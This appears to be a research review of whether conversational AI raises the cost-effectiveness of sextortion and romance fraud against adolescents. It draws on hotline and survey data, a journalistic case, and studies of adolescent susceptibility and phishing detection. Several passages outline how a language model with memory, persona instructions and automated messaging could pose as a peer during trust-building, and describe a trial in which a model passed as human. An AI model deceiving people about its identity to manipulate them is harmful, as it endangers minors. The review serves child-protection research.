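# Conversational AI and the sextortion and romance fraud of adolescents: evidence and safeguards

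## How these crimes work and where a conversational agent could take part

In financial sextortion, an offender threatens to share real or faked intimate images of a person unless that person pays. In romance fraud, the offender takes money by posing as a romantic partner or close friend. Both crimes rely on social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their own interest, without hacking a device. Both usually begin when a stranger starts a chat. Among minors, teenage boys are the most frequent targets of financial sextortion. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026).

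For most of their history, these crimes needed a person to write the messages. A language model, an AI system trained on text that can carry on a conversation, can now write fluent and friendly messages in the victim's language. Whether this makes the crimes cheaper or more effective against people aged roughly 10 to 17 depends on what the offender needs conversation for, which varies a good deal between offences.

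### The offences and their overlaps

NCMEC's *Sextortion*, a page for the general public, describes blackmail whose aim can be more sexual content from a child, sexual activity, or money. In *Testimony of Lauren Coffren*, Coffren (2025) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee on NCMEC's behalf that financial sextortion includes demands for substitutes for money, such as gift cards. Offenders who want more pictures or videos use the same threat, and anything the child sends gives them material for the next one.

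Demands for images may be more common than demands for money. The child-protection nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), and 285 of them had faced sextortion as minors. Of those 285, 39% reported a demand for more images and 22% a demand for money; respondents could name several demands. Boys and young men reported demands for money more often than demands for images (36% against 29%), while girls and young women reported demands for images more often than demands for money (43% against 13%).

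ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025) advise against the word "sextortion" on the grounds that it hides the exploitation of a child and risks trivialising it. ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, prefers "sexual extortion of children". Public warnings and crime statistics still use "sextortion", and Thorn uses both terms so that readers recognise the subject.

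Grooming means building a relationship with a minor in order to abuse or exploit them. Older legal definitions required a planned meeting in person, but ECPAT rejects that condition because the abuse can take place entirely online. American statistics use a broader category, "online enticement", which covers any online communication with a child that aims at a sexual offence. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts online enticement at 1.4 million reports, of which a little over 80,000 concerned sextortion.

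Romance-baiting is a variant of romance fraud that ends in a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. Their accounts suggest that adolescents are poor targets for this fraud, because operators drop people of limited means early on. It matters for protecting minors mostly indirectly, because it is the conversational crime that researchers have studied most closely in connection with language models, and its methods and workforce can be used for other crimes.

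One of these offences can turn into another. ECPAT notes that an offender may groom a child for months, then abruptly turn to threats once the child has sent a first image. Fraud can also become sextortion. International Justice Mission's *A Potential Nexus Between Forced Scamming and the Financially-Motivated Sextortion of Children* recounts press reports of a group in Cambodia that resorted to sexual blackmail when targets refused to invest. To see whether such groups also reach children, the organisation compared the IP addresses in about 1.2 million online-enticement reports with those that mobile phones had used at known scam compounds. It found a match in 18,017 reports. Because many unconnected people can use the same address, it then looked for connections close together in time. This left 493 reports, a tiny share of the total, that it considers likely to come from the compounds.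 International Justice Mission could not tell whether the groups had sought out children or had caught them in schemes aimed at everybody.

In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender offline, typically as a current or former partner or someone from school. An AI system that befriends strangers adds little to these cases.

### Contact, trust-building, extraction

These crimes have up to three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. At contact, the offender approaches a possible victim through social media, a game or a messaging app, nearly always under a false identity. During trust-building, the victim comes to see the false person as a friend, an admirer or a partner. During extraction, the offender gets money by persuading the victim to invest or lend it, or by threatening to expose them. This stage can last a long time, since a victim who pays once often faces another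 demand. NCMEC tells young people to seek help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely stops the blackmail, and stresses that the blackmailer is to blame.

The offences differ most clearly in the length of the middle stage. In romance-baiting it lasts weeks or months, with daily messages, and occupies much of the workforce. In financial sextortion this stage may hardly exist. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024), a briefing by an international coalition against online child abuse, puts the whole engagement at minutes to hours, and Coffren likewise writes that offenders carry out the crime "sometimes within hours".

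Thorn's figures show more variation in timing. Among victims who had knowingly sent an image to someone they knew only online, 29% received the first threat within a day and about three-quarters within a month. These percentages are based on only 56 people and cover demands of every kind. They also count time from when the victim sent the image, so they leave out any courtship before that point. Still, they suggest that cases that are over in an evening, which dominate official warnings, are one pattern among several. Offenders were moving away from slow grooming long before language models. ECPAT cites a 2013 British police assessment which found that offenders had already shifted their focus from winning trust first to gaining leverage quickly.

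According to WeProtect Global Alliance, financial sextortion moves quickly because offenders are after money and elaborate grooming takes too long to be worth it. The sums involved support this. Where the amount was known, about three-quarters of the victims who paid had paid $500 or less, while losses in romance-baiting often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only the larger sums justify two months of a worker's time.

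In romance-baiting, software that can hold a friendly conversation would replace labour that the offender already pays for or coerces. Financial sextortion involves much less trust-building, so the gain would have to come from approaching more people at once, handling the exchanges that follow a threat, or making a longer courtship affordable. The last possibility is the most worrying for adolescents, because offenders could then find it worthwhile to court them patiently even though they have little money. This is a conjecture about incentives, and none of these organisations has documented the practice.

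### From language model to conversational agent

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, keep up a role and refuse certain requests. Its text can sound warm and attentive because its training material includes many examples of people treating one another that way, and this tone can affect a reader whether or not the model feels anything.

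On its own, a language model is poorly suited to a long correspondence. It replies only when someone writes to it. It can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so it may lose something a person confided early in a long exchange, and it doesn't track the time that passes between messages. Gressel and colleagues ran into all of these obstacles when they set out to test, under ethical supervision, whether a model could keep up a week-long acquaintance with adult volunteers.

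A conversational agent combines a language model with components that fill these gaps. Memory keeps facts about the other person from one day to the next. Standing instructions give the model an aim and a persona, with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. Other software lets it start a conversation, or resume one after a silence, without a human typing. Legitimate companion apps and customer-service systems combine much the same parts, which is one reason it is hard to tell an agent's purpose from its parts alone. Whoever writes the instructions sets the purpose, and can step in at any moment, for instance to take over when it is time to ask for money.

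### Three uses of AI that are easily confused

Public discussion of "AI-enabled sextortion" tends to merge three things that affect the crime in quite different ways.

Faked images are the best documented use of AI in these crimes. An offender can use software to turn an ordinary photograph from a child's social media account into a false sexual image. Coffren points out that the offender then no longer needs to engage with the child and deceive them into sending anything, so the crime begins with the threat. In Thorn's survey, 13% of victims said the person threatening them had made an AI fake of them. Another 23% said the offender had used a picture of someone else and threatened to say it was the victim, a tactic that does not require AI. Offenders also use image tools to make a false identity look real, according to WeProtect Global Alliance. In those cases, the images support a conversation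 instead of replacing it.

Some offenders conduct the chat themselves and use a language model to polish messages, translate them or suggest replies. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this is everyday practice in scam compounds. It lets offenders reach victims whose language they do not speak and may make them sound more convincing. But each conversation needs a person's attention, so the number of victims an operation can handle still depends on the size of its staff.

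A conversational agent loosens that limit. The software can conduct many chats at once, while people set it up, supervise it and perhaps handle the extraction. Gressel and colleagues heard of groups that had automated parts of the contact stage, but of none that had completely automated trust-building. The line between such an agent and a writing aid is blurred. A worker who pastes the victim's last message into a model and sends back whatever it suggests still operates the chat, but the model already generates most of the worker's side of the conversation.

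Distinguishing between these uses matters when reading the statistics. Of the 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from a single company that had detected suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, so the total is not evidence of automated predators. Even a real surge in faked images would not show that offenders were using conversational agents. It might instead mean they were using them less, since an offender who can fabricate an image has less need to talk to anyone first.

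### Two questions without a direct test

Conversational agents could make these crimes worse by lowering their cost or by raising their success rate with adolescents. The cost is what an offender spends to complete one conversation, including wages, software and the many failed attempts. Success can be measured by the compliance rate, the share of people who do what the offender asks. Together, cost and compliance rate determine the uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with AI than without it.

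An agent's persuasiveness alone does not determine how much harm it could do. A conversation is profitable for the offender when the chance of success multiplied by the sum taken exceeds the cost of the conversation. An agent that is less persuasive than a practised human could do more harm in total if it costs so little that the offender can approach a hundred times as many children. Conversely, a very persuasive agent might change little in a crime that depends on keeping the victim frightened for a few hours and very little on trust.

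A direct test would randomly assign adolescents to a human or an AI stranger, have both strangers lie about who they are, and count how many adolescents gave in. The closest study is a trial by Gressel and colleagues, who describe it as the first study of a week-long relationship with a language model that passes for human. All 22 people who completed it were adults. An ethics board allowed the deception on the grounds that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling participants beforehand would have defeated the purpose, no honest design could replace it, and participants would learn the truth at the end. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, monitored the chats, kept them platonic, and stopped after seven days to limit emotional attachment. Instead of asking for money, the chat partners asked participants to install a harmless app.

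Hardly any of that reasoning applies to a 14-year-old. Research on minors depends on the consent of a parent or carer, which Thorn obtained even for an anonymous survey, and here the parent would be agreeing to let a stranger build a false friendship with their child. It would be very hard to defend the claim that the study posed only everyday risk, because it would imitate a crime after which, NCMEC reports, at least three dozen American boys have taken their own lives. No protocol could test whether a child would send an intimate image, the outcome of most interest, because asking for one is itself the offence. A harmless substitute such as the app would avoid that problem, but the results would lose most of their meaning. Gressel and colleagues concede that their compliance rates reflect trust and do not predict financial loss, and an installed app would be even less able to show how a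 frightened teenager responds to a threat.

Records of real cases cannot replace the experiment either, because a victim who never learns who or what was typing cannot report it. The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of sources, each with a different gap. Surveys and crime reports cover adolescents but seldom show whether software wrote the messages. Experiments can establish exactly what the software did, but their participants are adults. Interviews with insiders describe how offenders work, but mostly in frauds against people with savings. Cost calculations are only as reliable as the success rates used in them.

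## What crime reports, surveys and cases show about adolescent victims

Reports of financial sextortion are rising steeply. NCMEC, which runs the American hotline for child sexual exploitation, received more than 36,000 in 2024 and at least 50,000 in 2025. By August 2026 it had received over 40,000 that year, according to FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), an investigation by the American documentary series and the Associated Press (AP). At that pace, the total for 2026 will be at least 60,000.

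The number of reports is not the number of victims, because technology companies file most reports and two companies may report the same offender. In 2025, 77% of the reports the hotline received concerned users outside the United States. The public files fewer reports, but these come more directly from victims. When NCMEC knew who had made a public report of sextortion, it was the child or a parent in 94% of cases, and usually the child.

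The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has also warned of a surge. But the growth figure its director, Kash Patel, gave Congress came from NCMEC, according to Fox News' *sextortion scams against teen boys skyrocket after covid watchdog says*. His testimony is therefore not an independent measurement.

In the United Kingdom, under-18s can report an intimate image of themselves to Report Remove, a service run by the counselling line Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets abuse images taken offline. Analysts can block an image before anyone posts it, which makes a blackmailer's threat much weaker. According to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), the service received 1,894 reports in 2025, and analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of them. Of those 1,175 reports, 394 (34%) involved sextortion, up from 23% in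 2024.

Some press coverage mistook this share for a growth rate. The Guardian's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) described the 394 reports as 34% more than in 2024, but the real increase was much larger. The IWF's confirmed sextortion cases, nearly all of which came through Report Remove, rose from 175 in 2024 (STV News, *Number of websites selling child abuse images doubled last year*, 2026) to 397 in 2025, an increase the IWF puts at 127% (*‘On-demand premium access’ to children’s suffering as gangs reap profits*, 2026).

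Boys accounted for 98% of the British cases. Most victims were aged 14 to 17, though one report came from a child between 7 and 10. The IWF includes blackmail for more images as well as for money, so its count is broader than NCMEC's count of financial sextortion. By October 2026, reports for the year had passed the 2025 total, and boys accounted for 95% of them, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

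### Surveys of young people

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University found that nearly 15% of American middle and high school students, roughly 11 to 18 years old, said they had been victims of sextortion. FRONTLINE reports that this share has tripled in a decade, which implies it was about 5% a decade earlier.

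The same researchers found that teenagers who had faced sextortion were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. This association doesn't show how many of the attempts were due to the crime. The threats can cause acute distress, but a young person who is already isolated or unhappy may also be easier for an offender to approach.

Thorn's online survey in the autumn of 2024 produced a higher figure. Of all respondents, 24% said they had faced sextortion before they turned 18. Among those who were still minors, the figure was 20%. It was 36% for LGBTQ+ teenagers and 18% for others. Most victims were between 13 and 15 when it happened, but 16% were 12 or younger.

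Thorn's broad definition explains part of the high total. It counts any threat to share private sexual content unless the victim complies with a demand, whatever the demand is. A quarter of victims had faced pressure to stay in a relationship or return to one, which is more typical of a controlling partner than of a fraudster abroad. The 22% of victims who had faced a demand for money make up about 5% of the whole sample. That 5% is a better estimate of financial sextortion than the headline figure of one in four, although it is based on only about 63 people.

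Victims also told Thorn how they had responded to the demands: 18% had sent more sexual images and 15% had harmed themselves. Among victims who knew the offender only online, 8% were aware that the offender had carried out a threat, compared with 33% of those who knew the offender in person. The lower figure may be of some comfort to a frightened teenager, but the true rates could be higher, because a victim may never learn that someone has passed on an image.

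### A teenager in Canada and an offender in Lagos

Surveys and hotline counts contain little about the people who send the messages. The AP and FRONTLINE investigation is unusual because the journalists spoke to both sides of the same crime. A teenage boy in Canada, believing he was chatting with a girl, sent her an intimate photo. The supposed girl then demanded money and threatened to show the photo to his family, friends and boss. He said he panicked and sent $500, then asked whether they were done and learned that they were not.

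The person behind the profile was Ayomide, a student in his early twenties in Lagos, Nigeria, who was apprenticing at a barbershop. He had learned the crime from friends and carried it out on his phone. He told the journalists that he felt bad about it but needed to make money, and he shared the chat histories of some of his successful frauds. AP contacted the victim only after he turned 18. The victim had not talked about what happened, even with his family.

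This case shows that a young man with a phone and some advice from friends could frighten a stranger on another continent into paying within a single exchange. Blackmail scripts already circulate openly online, according to an AP summary in Daily Sitka Sentinel, *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). A language model that writes fluent messages would therefore be an alternative to text that offenders can already get for free. It might still help those who write poor English or want to run many chats at once.

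A single case cannot show how common any method is. Ayomide agreed to talk, which most offenders would not do, and he chose which chats to share. Most sextortion crimes are never solved, so the cases known in this detail are not a representative sample. Chat histories are also limited as evidence about AI use, because a message that a model drafted and a person sent looks the same in the log as one the person wrote.

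### Deaths after sextortion

Some young people have taken their own lives after sextortion. NCMEC reports at least three dozen such deaths, counting only teenage boys in the United States. FRONTLINE reports that Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has counted more than 60 worldwide among people under 18 since the end of 2021. Raffile's count may be higher because its scope is wider.

Counts of sextortion deaths tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a factsheet from an American training centre for police and other professionals, states, citing NCMEC, that 36 teenagers have died since 2021 as a direct result of sextortion. NCMEC itself reports "at least three dozen" deaths that it is aware of. A death is counted only if someone finds the messages and makes the connection, so all of these numbers are minimums. They also cannot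 show a trend, because families and investigators now know to look for this crime and may recognise it more often than they did in 2021.

Anyone facing such threats or having thoughts of suicide can get help. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the United Kingdom, Childline offers confidential support to anyone under 18.

### Why reports and surveys diverge

Surveys suggest far more cases than hotlines record. The United States has a little over 20 million residents aged 13 to 17. If one in twenty has faced a demand for money, that is about a million teenagers. Even spread over five years, this would be about 200,000 US cases a year, four times the number of reports NCMEC received worldwide in 2025. The calculation is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

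Shame is one reason crime reports undercount victims. In Thorn's survey, one victim in seven had told nobody, and only 23% had told their parents. The most common reaction was to try to block the offender, which may end the contact without leading to a report. Shame probably lowers the survey figures too, since some victims will not admit what happened even in an anonymous questionnaire.

Companies can report only what they detect, and they can see less when messages are end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the sender and receiver can read them. Offenders often move a conversation to an encrypted app soon after first contact. NCMEC believes the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% drop in its reports of all kinds in 2024, according to the AP summary in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The drop did not mean children were safer. Coffren told the Senate that in the same year NCMEC's systems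 flagged more than 1,400 reports a day in which a child appeared to be at imminent risk.

Changes in the law, by contrast, can increase the number of reports. The REPORT Act, a US law from spring 2024, requires companies to report the online enticement of children, just as they must report abuse images. Reports of enticement, which include financial sextortion, rose by 158% in 2025, and NCMEC acknowledges that the law affected this growth.

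Half-yearly figures suggest that the law may also have affected the count of financial sextortion. NCMEC received 13,842 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025). The annual totals imply about 22,000 in the second half of 2024 and between 26,000 and 27,000 in the second half of 2025. Most of the growth over those two years therefore came in the second half of 2024, in the months after the law passed. A real rise in crime could have produced the same pattern, so the timing is only suggestive. The law is also a weaker explanation for the rise in 2026 to 5,000 or more reports a month, from about 4,200 a month in 2025.

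The American totals depend heavily on a few large companies. Just over 300 companies sent reports to NCMEC in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of all the reports it received. If one of those five adopted a new detection tool or changed its private messaging, the national figure could change even if offenders' behavior did not.

Awareness campaigns also raise the number of reports, so a rise can be partly good news. During a six-week British campaign in 2024, reports to Report Remove from 13- to 15-year-olds rose by 90%, according to IWF's *How we build awareness, protect and influence*. A later summary, IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*, credits the campaign with a 77% rise in young people's reports. Shaun Friel, Childline's director, said the record 2025 figures left the service with "mixed feelings", because they reflect both a serious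 problem and a greater willingness to ask for help.

These influences do not fully offset each other, and nobody has measured how large each one is. They affect surveys less, because reporting laws and encrypted apps do not change what teenagers remember. The tripling in the school surveys is therefore stronger evidence of a real increase than any hotline count. However, Thorn notes that higher survey figures could partly reflect greater awareness or more willingness to disclose.

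### What the data record about AI

Some of these sources do record AI, but only in connection with images. NCMEC has tracked reports that involve generative AI since 2023, and their number grew by 1,325% from 2023 to 2024, according to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025). Fox News reported that Patel cited this figure to Congress as an increase in generative AI "leading to sextortion and child sexual abuse". However, the count covers every report linked to generative AI, whether or not it involves blackmail, and the growth is measured from the first year of tracking, when the numbers were still low.

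Apart from the bulk reports about AI training data, NCMEC counted over 182,000 reports for 2025 in which offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Some of those offenders may have used the images for sextortion, but the published totals do not link these reports to sextortion reports.

Report Remove has a more direct measure. Since 2025, children using the service have been able to mark an image as faked, whether by AI or by other editing. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and in 420 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The 2025 figure is about a fifth of the 1,894 reports the service received that year. (By coincidence, the IWF also confirmed 397 sextortion cases in 2025. The two groups are different but may overlap.) The counts of faked images depend on what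 the child believes, and they include images made by classmates as well as by blackmailers. Part of the increase in 2026 may come from more children noticing the new option.

These numbers, together with the AI fakes that some victims described to Thorn, are good evidence that faked images are now a regular part of the problem. No published count, including these, indicates whether the victim was chatting with a person or a program.

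Asking victims about AI on the reporting form would probably help little, because many don't know who they are dealing with. In Thorn's survey, boys and young men were much more likely than other victims to identify the offender as female, and 38% of all victims believed that the offender was another minor. Some were surely right, since many offenders are former partners or schoolmates. But 45% of those who faced sextortion online thought the offender had lied about their identity. The Canadian teenager would have described the offender as a girl until the threat arrived, and afterwards he could only have guessed. A victim who mistakes a student in Lagos for a girl of their own age is unlikely to notice that a language model wrote some of the replies. Evidence of AI use would have to come from other sources, such as an offender's seized phone or a technology company's records of account activity.

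### The rise began before capable chatbots

Because there is no direct record of AI use in the conversations, the timing of the increase is the best available check on whether AI caused it. Thorn dates the surge in financial sextortion to around late 2021. NCMEC began counting it separately in 2022, and Raffile's count of deaths starts at the end of 2021. ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot that could converse fluently, came out on 30 November 2022. The surge in the United States therefore began about a year before offenders had easy access to such a tool.

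Sextortion reports to the IWF in Britain rose sharply just after the release of ChatGPT, from 30 in all of 2022 to 191 in the first half of 2023, according to IWF's *'Deeply disturbing'* (2023). The timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed, because a crime that was already spreading in the United States could have reached British teenagers a year later without any help from software. Offenders who learn from their friends, as Ayomide did, can take up a profitable method quickly. Report Remove was also only a year or two old, and reports may have risen as more young people found out that it existed.

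The surge began too early for AI conversation to have caused it, but AI could have added to its growth since then. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios that in late 2023 the organisation noticed blackmail of children becoming much faster, whereas earlier interactions had lasted for days or even years. Offenders had chatbots by then, and a tool that drafts instant replies could plausibly shorten an exchange.

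But a shift towards financial motives, or wider use of faked images, would also shorten the average case. Conversational agents could make longer courtships practical. If offenders were already using them to court teenagers on a large scale, the reports should show longer conversations before the first threat, but NCMEC noticed that these conversations were getting shorter.

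## What studies of adolescents show about their vulnerability to manipulation

Crime reports show how many adolescents have told someone about an offender, but not whether adults would have resisted the same approach. Psychologists have compared adolescents and adults for decades, mostly in schools and laboratories. Their experiments involve no real criminals and seldom any AI, but they suggest which stages of these crimes adolescents are least equipped to handle, and therefore where persuasive AI could do the most harm.

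### Reward, self-control and peers

*The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) defends the best-known account of why adolescents take risks. In this model, the brain system that responds to reward and emotion becomes more sensitive early in adolescence, while the system that supports planning and self-restraint is still developing. This mismatch should make people most prone to risk between about 14 and 17. Most victims in the British sextortion reports were in the same age range, but this is weak support for the model, because children of that age are also more likely than younger ones to have their own phones and accounts.

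Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, argue that the model treats two different traits as one. Sensation seeking, an attraction to new and exciting experiences, rises in adolescence, but young people who score high on it tend to have better working memory, which helps with self-control. The other trait, acting without thinking, is associated with worse working memory and is a lasting problem for only a minority. Romer and colleagues also cite American surveys going back to 1975, in which teenagers used less alcohol, tobacco and marijuana when they saw these drugs as more dangerous. The correlation doesn't prove that warnings work, but it is evidence against the idea that adolescents ignore information about risk.

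A long-running American study supports part of this criticism. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, analysed answers from 7,558 people, collected every two years between the ages of 12 and 25. Only about a third belonged to a group whose sensation seeking outweighed their impulse control, and this group smoked, drank and used marijuana the most. In the other two groups, impulse control was roughly as strong as sensation seeking, or stronger, from the start. The questionnaire measured each trait only crudely, with three items. Still, if the imbalance affects a minority, an average for "teenagers" is a poor guide to any one of them, and an offender who can contact very many people can find vulnerable teenagers even if the average teenager isn't vulnerable.

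Reasoning matures earlier than self-restraint. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports on 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, who each spent two hours on computerised tests. Three tests of memory and verbal fluency measured "cognitive capacity", the basis of calm reasoning. Four others measured "psychosocial maturity": resistance to peers, willingness to wait for a larger reward, learning to avoid bad bets, and pausing to plan before acting.

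Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. They therefore propose a legal age limit of perhaps 16 for decisions people can make calmly, and one of 18 or later for decisions made under time pressure, strong emotion or coercion.

Age is only a rough guide to psychosocial maturity. It explained about 9% of the differences in maturity, so many 15-year-olds scored higher than many adults. In Jordan and Kenya, psychosocial maturity did not vary significantly with age, which suggests that upbringing and culture matter as well as biology.

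The tests also did not frighten anyone, so the claim about coercion is an inference from milder tasks, such as a gambling game. *The Role of Affective Control in Emotion Regulation During Adolescence* describes a 2016 experiment by Cohen and colleagues that came a little closer to frightening people. Participants had to hold back a response while expecting an unpleasant noise, while expecting to win money, or in a neutral state. In the neutral state, performance improved steadily with age, but under threat or excitement its relationship with age was a curve instead of a straight line. A teenager's impulse control when calm is therefore an unreliable guide to how they will react when someone threatens them.

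*Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (Steinberg and Monahan, 2007) found that resistance to peers grew steadily between ages 14 and 18, with little change before or after. The study combined data on more than 3,600 Americans aged 10 to 30, over half of whom were young offenders or people in detention. Participants chose which of two descriptions fitted them better, such as someone who values being an individual or someone who values fitting in. The pattern held across all the groups, but the data are self-reported.

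Steinberg and Monahan cite a 2005 experiment that measured risk-taking in a task. Exposure to peers doubled risk-taking among middle adolescents, raised it by half among college students, and had no effect on adults.

A more relevant finding for online crime is that adolescents can be influenced by peers who are absent or do not exist. In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, participants aged 11 to 18 rated how likely they were to do something helpful or harmful, then saw ratings that supposedly came from other adolescents and answered again. Younger participants changed their answers more, becoming more willing to do helpful things and less willing to do harmful ones. This decline in influence from age 11 conflicts with Steinberg and Monahan's finding that little changes before 14, perhaps because their study asked people to describe themselves, while this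 one observed how they responded.

Peers can make adolescents more careful too. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* compared how much teenagers' and adults' opinions changed participants' ratings of how risky various situations were. When the teenagers' ratings were more cautious than the participants' own, younger participants moved towards them more than older participants did. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences between children and the two adult groups remained significant, so the result is uncertain for adolescents. If it holds for them, a warning about sextortion may influence them more when it comes from another teenager than from a teacher.

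### Different weaknesses in trust-building and extraction

Applied to these crimes, the research suggests that adolescents are exposed in different ways before and after the threat.

During trust-building, the main danger is probably that the offender passes for a peer, which gives them an influence a strange adult would not have. Many of the victims in Thorn's survey believed they were dealing with another minor. The wish to belong, interest in a possible partner and the excitement of a new acquaintance also help the offender. There is usually no hurry at this stage, so a 16-year-old could in principle reason about the situation as well as an adult. But good reasoning helps only when something prompts doubt, and a friendly chat may contain nothing suspicious for days, which is a problem for adults too.

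Once the offender makes a threat, the victim has to decide while frightened and rushed, the conditions in which Icenogle and colleagues expect immaturity to matter most. The closest evidence comes from police interviews. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* cites an analysis by Gross and Shaffer of 873 people in the United States who were cleared after wrongful convictions. Of those who were under 18, 42% (39 of 92) had falsely confessed, compared with 8% (56 of 719) of adults with no known mental disorder or impairment.

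A false confession resembles a sextortion payment in that both may end an unbearable situation but lead to serious harm later. However, the fivefold gap between minors and adults comes only from people who were convicted and later cleared. A confession makes conviction more likely, and police may question teenagers differently from adults, so the gap cannot show how much more often minors would give in to blackmail.

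Children may also yield to a person in authority without any threat. In an experiment in *Lie for Me*, 54 children watched a chemist perform a magic show. When they described the show freely, none claimed that the chemist had broken a test tube. When an interviewer then openly asked them to say so, 34 did. A week later, after hearing that the first interviewer had made mistakes, most of the 34 took the accusation back. A child risks little by accusing a stranger, so this is far from blackmail, but it is encouraging that contact with another adult was enough to undo much of the first one's influence so quickly.

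Older adolescents reason about as well as adults when they are not rushed, which fits NCMEC's advice to seek help before deciding whether to pay. A parent, friend or helpline worker can give them time to think.

Software that could sound like a patient, attentive 15-year-old would probably help offenders more with trust-building, where they have to pass as a peer, than with extraction, where a blunt threat can be enough. None of these studies tested such software, so this is an inference from how adolescents' weaknesses differ between the two stages.

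### Recognising phishing

In phishing, someone sends messages that falsely appear to come from a trusted organisation, usually to obtain passwords or personal data. It is a poor model of grooming because it involves little or no relationship. But researchers can test it safely with minors, and the tests show how well minors detect a lie when they know that some of the material may be false.

Nicholson, Javed and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Teenagers’ Ability to Detect Phishing Messages*, asked 83 English adolescents aged 12 to 17 to tell genuine messages from fraudulent ones. They were right 59% of the time, not much better than chance, and older participants did no better than younger ones. Participants were no more accurate when they knew the service a message claimed to come from, but they made riskier decisions when they did not know it.

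A much larger international survey suggests that a smaller group is at risk. The 2018 PISA tests, which compare the skills of 15-year-olds across countries, included a question about an email that told the reader they had won a smartphone and should click a link. According to the Sixth Form Colleges Association's *How many 15-year-olds would get scammed by a spam email?*, an average of 14% of students rated clicking the link as appropriate. The share was 9% in the United Kingdom and ranged from 4% in Japan to 30% in Mexico. Such a large gap between teenagers of the same age can hardly come from brain development. Education, experience with email and attitudes to rules are more likely causes.

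The 14% figure comes from answers about an imaginary and fairly crude email, so it doesn't predict how many teenagers would click on a convincing one. The higher error rate in the English study doesn't contradict it, because those errors included genuine messages that teenagers mistook for fraud.

Training can help younger children spot phishing emails. In a Dutch study by Lastdrager and colleagues, 353 children aged 8 to 13 sorted emails into genuine and false, and some of them had first attended a 40-minute talk designed for their age. These children did better than those who had not attended, and older children did better than younger ones. It is unclear whether such a talk would help against someone who pretends to be a friend, because a phishing email contains clues that a child can learn to check, such as an odd sender's address, while a friendly stranger may offer none.

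These studies had no adults for comparison. *The Kids Are All Right* (Bouma-Sims, Klucinec and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first to compare adolescents with adults directly, with 85 Americans aged 13 to 17 and 205 adults. The fraud was a YouTube video that promised free currency for the game Roblox or free access to the music service Spotify. Participants saw search results, then a video, then a recording of someone visiting the website, and at each step said what an imaginary friend looking for such an offer should do.

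Across both age groups, 84% of participants rated the false video as probably or definitely fraudulent and 9% thought it was legitimate. Teenagers were not significantly worse than adults at recognising the fraud, and they were more likely to recommend reporting the video. But they were also more likely to have searched for free Roblox currency, so they may come across this fraud more often.

The result has several limitations. Participants were unusually suspicious, with only 52% recognising genuine offers as genuine. The sample was slightly too small to rule out a modest difference between the age groups. The adults were experienced online survey workers, who may know more about technology than most people, which would tend to make the teenagers look worse. The teenagers came from somewhat wealthier homes. Most importantly, participants were advising an imaginary friend, so they had no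 emotional stake in the outcome. Bouma-Sims and colleagues therefore tested calm judgement, which matures early, and their finding fits what developmental psychology would predict for such a task.

### Recognising a false identity

Working out who is typing is closer to what a child has to do when faced with grooming. May-Chahal's *Can you spot a stranger on the net?* describes an experiment in two secondary schools in the north of England. With parental consent, pupils chatted over a closed school network with "strangers", who were either other pupils or teachers posing as children. The pupils then guessed the stranger's age and gender and explained their reasons.

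Only 16% of 743 guesses were correct. The rate rose from 10% among the youngest pupils, aged 11 and 12, to 22% among those aged 15 and 16. The guesses about gender are harder to interpret, because May-Chahal reports that 10% of 260 were right, far below the half that random guessing should produce, and does not explain why.

The pupils' reasons are more useful than the scores. They believed a stranger was their own age because the stranger used slang and common spelling mistakes, worried about weight or friendships, or talked about needing a lift from an adult. Anyone who knows how teenagers write can imitate all of these, and language models are trained on a great deal of such writing. The pupils who suspected an adult judged by the stranger's manner. One found the slang too heavy and practised, and another found the stranger too "chummy". This kind of detection depends on the impostor making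 mistakes, which a better imitation would remove.

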